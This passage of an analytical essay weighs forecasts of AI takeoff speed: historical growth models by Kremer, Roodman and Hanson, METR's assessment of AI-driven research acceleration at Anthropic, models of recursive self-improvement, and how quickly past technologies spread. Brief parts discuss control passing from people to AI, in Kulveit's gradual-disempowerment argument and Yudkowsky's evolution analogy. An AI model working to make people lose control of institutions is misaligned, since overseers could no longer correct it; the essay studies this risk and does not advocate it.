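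Opponents would also need enough time to organise. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical model of firms that employ people, machines or both, describes two ways people could be displaced. If firms mix the two, the human share falls smoothly as AI improves. If each firm uses only people or only machines, the firms that use people can all disappear at once when machines become cheaper. Suppose a product costs $100 to make with people and $150 with machines, and the machine cost falls by 10% a year. For three years nobody loses a job. In the fourth year the machine cost falls to $98, and every firm that relies on people is too expensive. Workers would then lose their jobs suddenly even though the technology had improved gradually, and nobody could have predicted the losses from employment figures.

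### Where the four views part

The first three views differ mainly on speed. The fast view depends on whether better software alone can keep AI research accelerating. The forecast of an industrial explosion depends on whether machines can do every job needed to make more machines, and on how long the factories take to build. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on whether laws, liability and the slow work of reorganising would still hold AI back once it could do whole jobs and help with that reorganising.

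Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people can keep control of institutions that no longer need them, a question that remains even if change is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on firms, courts and governments to set conditions on each new use of AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode those conditions. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a firm or country can keep insisting on human control when its rivals don't.

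## Whether the history of human growth points to a faster next stage

An automated economy that doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible after some years of rebuilding, would double about 23 times as often as today's economy. Industrial countries have never grown nearly that fast, but people who study the last 10,000 years find that growth has sped up enormously before. Some think the pattern points to another speed-up this century. Because the pattern concerns population and output, it bears on how much machines might produce but hardly on who would be in charge.

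### What held people back

For most of human existence, there were very few people to invent anything. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses estimates of one million people 300,000 years ago and four million in 10,000 BC. Technology barely changed in that time. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes very limited progress over tens of thousands of years, even if modern human brains are only 40,000 years old, which is disputed.

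Small groups could also lose what they knew. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and the Tasmanians later lost the ability to make bone tools. On the much smaller Flinders Island nearby, the population died out after about 4,000 years of isolation. Knowledge lasted only if each generation taught it to the next, and a child needed well over a decade to learn an adult's skills.

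The climate may have mattered too. People took up farming in several unconnected regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, and a change in human brains could hardly explain that coincidence.

AI systems would escape some of these limits because companies can copy them. If OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the first expert-level system would start with a large population. Each copy would have everything the original had learned, and a company could store the copy indefinitely. But each copy would need a chip to run on, so the slow step would be making chips rather than raising children. Machines would still need energy and minerals, and an experiment on a crop would still take a growing season.

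### More people, more ideas

Kremer built a model on the link between the number of people and the number of ideas. Land is fixed, so output is *A* × *P*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *P* is population, and α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is then *A* × *P*^(α−1).

Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises when income is above some basic level and falls when it is below, so that income always returns to that level. Better technology therefore produces more people, not richer ones. If income per person stays constant,

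growth rate of P = growth rate of A / (1−α)

If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that everyone can eventually use the invention. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g × P

Putting the two together gives a growth rate for population of kP, where k = g/(1−α). The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population, so

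dP/dt = kP²

The solution is P(t) = 1/(1/P₀ − kt), where P₀ is the starting population. The population becomes infinite at t = 1/(kP₀), because a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

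In Kremer's data, population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people. On that figure alone, the 1960 population of three billion would have become infinite in 2023. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve in 1960 and announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

The model does describe the broad pattern. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that isolated Tasmania and separated other regions. The model predicts that larger regions, which began with more people, would advance faster.

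| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The four regions ranked in the same order by level of technology as by land area, which Kremer says had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. This is suggestive, but a larger landmass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate. When Kremer set his model to match the density of Europe, Asia and Africa, it predicted only about a sixth of the actual density in the Americas.

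### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Technology can improve faster and faster, but people can have children only so quickly. Kremer shows that once technology grows faster than population, income per person starts to rise, and richer families eventually choose to have fewer children. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

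The fall in birth rates helps to explain why income per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, even though the growth of world output has sped up over the past 10,000. More output used to lead to more people, who could then have more ideas, but it no longer does. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argues that models in which ideas come from economic activity can explain both patterns once they allow for this change.

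Machine workers might restore that link. A company that earns more can buy more machines, and it has no reason to want fewer as it gets richer. If the machines also had useful ideas, more output would again lead to more inventors. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article by Hanson, suggests that building machine workers as fast as companies needed them could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate.

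Even then, nothing would become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least a month, output can become enormous but remains finite on every date. Kremer's simple equation reaches infinity because it assumes that population responds instantly to better technology. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite, for instance if dA/dt = A × log A. An infinite result therefore indicates that an equation omits a limiting factor, though growth could still be very fast before that factor takes effect.

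### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman applied the idea of accelerating growth to world output and added random shocks, because history includes events such as the Black Death. Without the shocks, his equation is

growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

Growth is steady if *B* is 0, but with any *B* above 0 it speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives 0.5 to 0.75 from similar data.

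He used a simple example to explain why an economy might behave like this. Suppose it has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, equipment and skills produce twice the output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation the economy has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. If technology had stayed fixed, output would only have doubled each time.

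Roodman ran 10,000 simulations of history starting in 10,000 BC, and actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated results. When he started the simulations in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) keeps the same median.

The model fits the data closely overall, but with two long runs of errors. For each date, Roodman fitted the model to earlier data only and compared its prediction with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier pattern implied. Since 1990, growth has been consistently slower than the model predicts.

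For this reason the date of 2047 deserves little weight. World output would have to reach about $500 trillion in 2037 (in 1990 dollars), nearly seven times its 2019 level, to stay on the smooth version of Roodman's curve. Growth of 3% a year would produce about $125 trillion. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and that instability could lead to either explosive growth or collapse. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, his model produced a collapse instead of an explosion.

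### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with a jump between each. He fitted two versions of this model. One adds the growth modes together, and the other, which he prefers, lets a new mode take over gradually.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, modes added together | Doubling time, preferred version |
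|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| An intermediate mode from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions fit the data with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for a simple curve that reaches infinity. But they have more adjustable numbers than the simple curve, so they would fit better even if the modes were not real.

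Farming economies doubled about 250 times as often as hunting ones, and the industrial economy has doubled about 60 times as often as farming ones. If the economy now doubles every 15 years and the next stage is 60 times as fast, it will double every three months and grow 16-fold in a year. This estimate depends on the speed-up and the current doubling time we assume.

| Doubling time before the jump | After a 60-fold speed-up | After a 250-fold speed-up |
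|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (Hanson's preferred version) | 5 weeks | 9 days |
| 15 years (his simpler version) | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | 4.6 months | 5 weeks |

The IEEE Spectrum article starts from a doubling time of 15 years but gives a new one of "somewhere from a week to a month", which fits the 6.3-year row much better. That row is the least believable. If a mode with a 6.3-year doubling time had been taking over, world growth should have been rising towards 12% a year, but by Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

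The estimate depends even more on how we count the jumps. Hanson's simpler version splits industrialisation into two steps, a 15-fold speed-up and then a fourfold one. If the next jump resembled either, the economy would double every one to four years. From the same history, we can therefore get a doubling time of three weeks or four years.

History is an even weaker guide to when a jump might come. Hanson assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, and his dates for the next jump range from 1963 to 2162, depending on which mode he copies and which version of his method he uses. He also tested both versions using only data up to 1900. The simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold because it put the arrival of industry too late.

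Hanson's account suggests a warning sign of a new growth mode. A small part of the economy would already be growing at the new rate long before it affected world output, so anyone watching only the total would notice very late.

### One acceleration or separate jumps?

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the early data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated steadily or in separate jumps. When he fitted a curve to population before 1700, he could not rule out growth at a constant rate. He gave this result little weight because the population figures were so unreliable.

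The studies are also less independent than they seem. Hanson (2000) explains that the economic historian Brad De Long estimated early output from population, using a relationship that held from roughly 1850 to 1950. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces De Long's early figures, and much of the economist Angus Maddison's pre-1500 work, to an atlas of population by McEvedy and Jones. Kremer relied on the same atlas, though he found a similar pattern in three other sets of estimates. De Long warns, in a text on Equitable Growth's site, that agreement between estimates does not make them correct.

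Christiano thought the data were good enough to reject a constant growth rate before the Industrial Revolution. His argument works with Kremer's figures, which put population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 610 million in 1700. If population had always grown at the rate it did after the year 1, it would have increased more than 1,800-fold in the 10,000 years before. It actually increased about 42-fold, which looks like decisive evidence of acceleration only if the estimate for the year 1 is roughly right. If the population that year was really about 290 million, 70% higher than Kremer's figure, the growth rates before and after would be the same.

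Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy, but that the important question is whether it rises at all. He accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, but noted that this doesn't imply a calmer future. If Hanson's jumps continued, the one after next could come within days and bring doubling times measured in seconds. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that separate growth modes would weaken the case for explosive growth this century only somewhat.

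This reply is right about Hanson's extrapolation but doesn't fully answer Garfinkel. If each jump had its own causes, such as high wages and cheap coal in England, the earlier jumps give us no particular reason to expect another. We would need separate evidence that AI could cause one.

Newer data suggest a mixture of gradual acceleration and sudden change. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population doubled about every 1,900 years until 3000 BC, and that growth then accelerated gradually until around 1700, when it suddenly became about four times as fast. He attributes that break to industry and fossil fuels. But Garfinkel points out that coal made little difference to growth before the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain a break in 1700.

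The Industrial Revolution was gradual by Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which Kokotajlo applied to past output. The test compares each doubling of output only with earlier doublings, whereas Roodman found the nineteenth century surprising because he compared it with a trend. Kokotajlo found two apparent jumps, both around the rise of farming. To judge the older one, he had to assume that output took around 45,000 years to double before 10,000 BC.

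### Two readings of human evolution

Economic data also leave out the change that matters most to Yudkowsky, the appearance of humans. Humans and chimpanzees share ancestors who lived several million years ago. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and humans decide whether chimpanzees survive. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a fairly modest improvement in a mind can bring an abrupt increase in power.

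Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI will come before a very powerful one. Yudkowsky answered that *Homo erectus* was likewise a slightly worse human, and came first. His point was that *Homo erectus* did not build a slightly worse civilisation. Another participant noted that *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago, in roughly the last two-thousandth of the history of life. The same fraction of 65 years of AI research is about 12 days. There is no reason to think the two histories scale in this way, but the comparison illustrates how little warning Yudkowsky thinks people might get.

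Christiano replies in *Takeoff speeds* that natural selection did not reward apes for inventing technology, so their skill at it could stay near zero for millions of years and then rise quickly once it began to help them survive. But companies choose AI systems for their usefulness at every stage, so the weaker systems should already be doing valuable work. The wide use of coding agents before anyone has built a superhuman researcher fits his reading so far.

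Both sides can use an explanation from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks that people became powerful mainly by accumulating knowledge over generations and that individual human brains are less impressive than they seem. On this account, the jump came when people began to learn things faster than they forgot them, which can happen only once. An AI that was slightly better than people at adding to existing knowledge might then only speed up the existing economy. But many of the limits on how fast people accumulate knowledge are biological. People learn slowly, grow old and cannot duplicate a skilled colleague, and an AI without those limits might still become much faster than people at accumulating knowledge.

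Evolution is also the only one of these precedents in which a new kind of mind gained control over others. People ran both the farming and industrial economies, so the history of economic output includes no example of control passing from people to something else.

### What so few transitions can show

The record contains two large increases in the growth rate of output, or three transitions if we include the appearance of humans, so no law keeps the growth rate constant. Someone in 1700 who expected the future to resemble the previous thousand years would have been badly wrong. We therefore can't dismiss much faster growth just because no living person has seen it.

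Two speed-ups are far too few to predict the size of a third. Even if all three came from the same distribution, the third would have a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first two, and would be as likely to fall below 60-fold as above 250-fold. Farming and industry were also not independent, because industry grew out of farming societies and used what they had built. And we can't infer from either whether AI would have the same kind of effect.

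Kremer's mechanism is more useful than the fitted curves because it identifies what would have to change. If machines can take the place of the additional people that rising output once supported, growth could accelerate again. Otherwise, the mechanism implies a slowdown, because the number of people who can have new ideas will stop rising. In his 2026 paper, Roodman describes growth settling at 2.5% a year or less as a reasonable forecast in that case.

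## Whether automated AI research is speeding itself up

In Kremer's model, better technology supported more people, who then had more ideas. If machines can restart that loop, the effect should appear first in AI research, where AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. By November 2026, there was reasonable evidence that AI had sped up research at one leading company. It is much less clear that each gain could keep producing further gains without a constantly growing supply of chips and staff, as the forecasts with the shortest timelines require.

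### Two years of progress in one

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records, including test scores for unreleased models, data on algorithms and computing power, staff surveys and counts of code. They also interviewed about 15 people. They published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

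METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

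METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of it but warned that this figure was very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which Lifland and colleagues also inferred for their forecast. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

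METR's estimate depends partly on newer, unreleased models that outsiders can't test. Including them makes it higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change in pace.

Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence either. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, which makes its judgement more credible, but its staff disagreed about how to interpret what they had seen.

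The 1.9 figure could be too high for two other reasons. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI improves fastest at those. Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like acceleration. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and a whole-year average would understate them.

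In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the document's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR also judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

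The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic wrote in the document it filed to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too uncertain to show which of them is right.

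Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. In the statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

### From more code to faster progress

The companies' published figures on automation sound more dramatic than a doubling. Chan and colleagues collect several of them. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports using AI in nearly every part of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves writing code.

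But a company can automate most of its coding without moving much faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked through one case. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. A standard economic formula then gives

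researcher's output = (code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

Eight times as much code therefore makes a researcher about 2.8 (8^0.5) times as productive. Kwa found that this answer hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other. He calls the conclusion his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

Progress also depends on computing power, since a researcher who thinks of ideas three times as fast still has to test them on the same chips. Kwa uses a rough rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of progress is labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

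AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. The last column of the table allows for this.

| Quantity | Increase, taking all code at face value | Increase, allowing for wordier code |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8× | 4.4× |
| Researcher's output | 2.8× | 2.1× |
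| Pace of progress | 1.8× | 1.5× |

Both results fall within METR's range, so eight times as much code is compatible with progress less than twice as fast. Both results could still be too high, because people who can produce code easily also produce code they barely need.

Staff estimates fit less well. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make progress almost four times as fast, while a productivity gain of only about 3.5 times would be enough to double it. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, with good reason, because programmers in its earlier trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk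 report, METR (2026) had also criticised the company for relying on a survey with too few people and poorly framed questions.

### Sixteen minutes of work at OpenAI

Naam argues that measurements of real work contradict the idea that AI is close to automating research. In September, OpenAI published monthly data on how often its AI systems succeeded at research tasks of different lengths, and it extended the data in November. Google published a similar chart for a single period. By Naam's reading, Google's systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, and OpenAI's systems do so on tasks that would take 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because it allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

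These times are far shorter than test scores suggest. Estimates that use the Epoch index to extend METR's measurements are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the particular system might finish up to ten times as fast. Even then, the estimates would be three or four times as long as the companies' figures. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

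This is good evidence against the view that AI can already run long research projects alone. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people. A researcher who delegates thirty 15-minute tasks a day could save a lot of time even if no system could work unsupervised for an afternoon. Success rates for tasks of a given length can also stay flat while systems improve, if researchers give the better systems harder tasks.

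### How strong the feedback is

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with what companies spent on it. According to Noahpinion's summary, progress has accelerated, but each further unit has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam adds that in their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, so it is unclear how much AI itself contributed.

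METR's finding is only partial evidence that automated AI research is speeding itself up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also spend money on staff, data and chips for experiments. METR had figures for several of these and still credited AI with most of the acceleration, though readers can't see how it separated AI's contribution from the effects of this other spending.

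The feedback equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through the exponent β, so the growing difficulty doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. An explosion depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to outweigh that difficulty.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure this directly. Let *E* be the percentage by which software improvements speed up when the existing software is 1% better. It has two parts:

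E = direct effect + (effect of software on capability × effect of capability on research)

The first part is the direct effect of earlier discoveries, which can make later ones easier or harder. The second is the feedback through AI, in which better software makes more capable systems that find more improvements. If *E* is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers and chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

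They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helped engineers. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive, while a 9% gain would make it about 2.4 times as productive. They call the calculation rough, and found that the gain per point had been rising.

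A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose the inputs from outside the loop, such as people and chips, push research forward at a combined growth rate *n*. In this kind of model, progress eventually settles at

pace = n / (1 − E)

If AI raises *E* from 0.2 to 0.6, the pace doubles, from 1.25*n* to 2.5*n*. But if the company then stops adding people and chips, *n* falls to zero and progress gradually slows. METR's doubling and the September estimate are therefore compatible. (Cunningham works at METR.) As *E* approaches 1, small increases have large effects, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 would double the pace again.

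### What r is worth knowing to one decimal place

Other estimates cover what would happen after full automation, when the loop would be strongest. Ho and Whitfill used past progress in three subfields of AI to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Whether *r* is 1.2 or 1.9 matters a great deal. The table assumes, as Chan and colleagues did, that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and it sets β to 1 for simplicity.

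| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 107% | Never |
| 1.07 | 95% | About 7 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.4 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | 9 months |

An *r* barely above 1 technically produces an explosion, but one slow enough to span one or two election cycles. The historical data are also limited. They come from years when people did nearly all the research and computing power grew rapidly, so it is hard to separate the effect of the researchers' work from the effect of more computing power.

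The starting pace is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computation needed to match the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic training task fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, half the pace assumed in the table. Starting from this slower pace would double all the times in the last column.

### More tasks or more copies

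The models behind *r* usually treat better software as a larger number of identical researchers. Ord points out that they therefore describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. A system that also became smarter might do better than the models predict, so he suggests treating their predictions as something like a lower bound.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets done per chip on those tasks. Tadepalli finds that progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

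Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. If AI learns to do every task, the company has the equivalent of at most 10,000 researchers, because the same chips now have to cover every task. Suppose instead that AI can do only half the tasks but becomes so efficient that it needs almost no computing power. The researchers all move to the other half, which then limits how much research the company can do. Using Tadepalli's estimate of how well one task can make up for another, research increases by at most about sixfold.

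He calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and the lower one decides the outcome:

| Improvement | Central estimate of return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

When he ran the model many times over the full range of uncertain inputs, 49% of the runs led to an explosion. That is close to the 50% that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill had given a year earlier, but both figures mostly reflect how little is known.

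Tadepalli gets the capability figure from METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI can complete half the time, which have doubled every four to seven months. Naam's data matter most here, because if the time horizon on real research tasks grows more slowly than on METR's tests, the return on capability is also lower. The horizon on real tasks would have to grow less than a third as fast as on the tests to bring 3.45 down to 1. Growth in Naam's figures for June to October does look much slower than the forecasts, but a few months of data from one company are too little to show that the difference is that large.

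### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and to test ideas. Testing could be the most serious obstacle. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 large experiments at a time. A million automated researchers would produce far more ideas than the company could test, and most of the extra labour could only go into making a better choice of which 100 experiments to run.

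The company could escape this limit if small experiments reliably showed what works in full-size models. With test models a hundredth of the size, the company could run 10,000 tests on the same chips. Researchers already make some predictions from very small models, but some ideas work only at small scale and others only at large scale. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data available rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has shown whether they have to.

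METR found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its picture of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also keeps adding chips, so the finding can't show how quickly the same researchers would progress with a fixed supply of chips, which the models of self-sustaining acceleration assume.

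### Training time and data

A system can't help design its successor until its own training, which takes months, has finished. Companies can shorten the gap between models by overlapping the work on them. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. But a model that finishes training in September can't have shaped the design of one that began training in July, so frequent releases don't prove that the full cycle, from one model to a successor it helped design, has become equally short.

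Ord expects any phase of faster-than-exponential growth to end once each cycle of AI improving AI can't get any shorter. That still leaves room for a lot of progress. If each generation took three months and used its chips four times as efficiently as the last, efficiency would rise 256-fold in a year.

A lack of data may hold back some abilities much more than others. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace, according to Chan and colleagues. In mathematics and programming, systems now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, argues that AI research is similar because an AI can change a training program, see whether the result improves and try again. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

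His comparison works for improvements that a quick test can confirm, but less well for deciding which problem is worth months of computing time, because feedback on that decision comes slowly and only once. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could become very good at the narrow skills measured in AI research without improving much at other valuable work. In biology, for example, it would still have to learn from slow and expensive experiments. AI research could therefore speed up while the systems available to much of the economy improve at an ordinary pace.

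### Tasks that still need people

Researchers know least about which parts of AI research will be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate, but they have no data on which tasks those will be or how much they would slow the rest of the research. GPT-6 still fails at some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days. According to McCandlish's summary, METR's view was that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

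METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If so, AI research could speed up quite suddenly. While people still have to choose the experiments, faster coding leaves more results waiting for them to interpret. Once AI can choose the experiments too, the same coding speed becomes much more valuable. Greenblatt's rule uses fixed exponents, so it can't predict such a change.

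### The numbers that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be how quickly the leading models become more efficient, meaning how much less computing power they need each year for the same tasks. Existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the runs with efficiency progress in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

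Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report a similar breakdown to governments and outside auditors. If labour became vastly cheaper and companies responded by spending nearly everything on experiments, chips would probably be limiting research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask what share of technical advances comes from AI. That would be more informative than the share of code AI writes, because a system can write 80% of the code without contributing any of the ideas.

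A company could test thousands of ideas on small models and record how many still worked on large ones, which would show whether experiments have to get larger as models do. It could also randomly assign projects to teams with older or newer AI systems and compare how much progress they made with the same chips, rather than rely on employees' estimates of their own speed.

The most direct test of whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration would be to observe progress after a company's computing capacity and staff stopped growing. Progress that kept speeding up would show that it can, while a slowdown within a few months would suggest that AI had only been multiplying the effect of other inputs.

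Anthropic has already shown METR many of these figures, including its history of algorithmic efficiency and its spending on AI agents. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That is a good reason to keep techniques secret, but a weaker one for withholding a growth rate or a breakdown of spending, because competitors would learn much less from those about how to copy the work.

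## How quickly earlier technologies changed economies and governments

If AI research keeps speeding up, AI capability will rise before economic output, which can grow only once firms put the new systems to work. That took decades with steam, electricity and computers, although the delay shortened from about 80 years for steam to about 20 for the personal computer.

### Three dates for each technology

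| Technology | First practical use | Majority adoption | Clear effect on productivity | Years from first use to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769 (Watt's patent) | Soon after 1830 (share of power) | 1850–70 | About 80 |
| Electric motors, US factories | 1883 | About 1919 (share of power) | 1919–29 | About 36 |
| Personal computers, US | Mid-1970s | About 2000 (households) | 1996–2001 | About 20 |
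| Mobile phones, world | About 1980 | 2007–08 (subscriptions per person) | No separate date | – |
| AI chatbots, world | 2022 | Not yet | Not yet clear | – |

The starting dates make some of these technologies look faster than they were. Mine owners had used Thomas Newcomen's less efficient steam engines for decades before James Watt patented his. If we count from the first commercial computers of 1951, computing took 45 years. Mobile phones have no separate productivity date because economists usually combine them with computers and other communications equipment in growth accounts.

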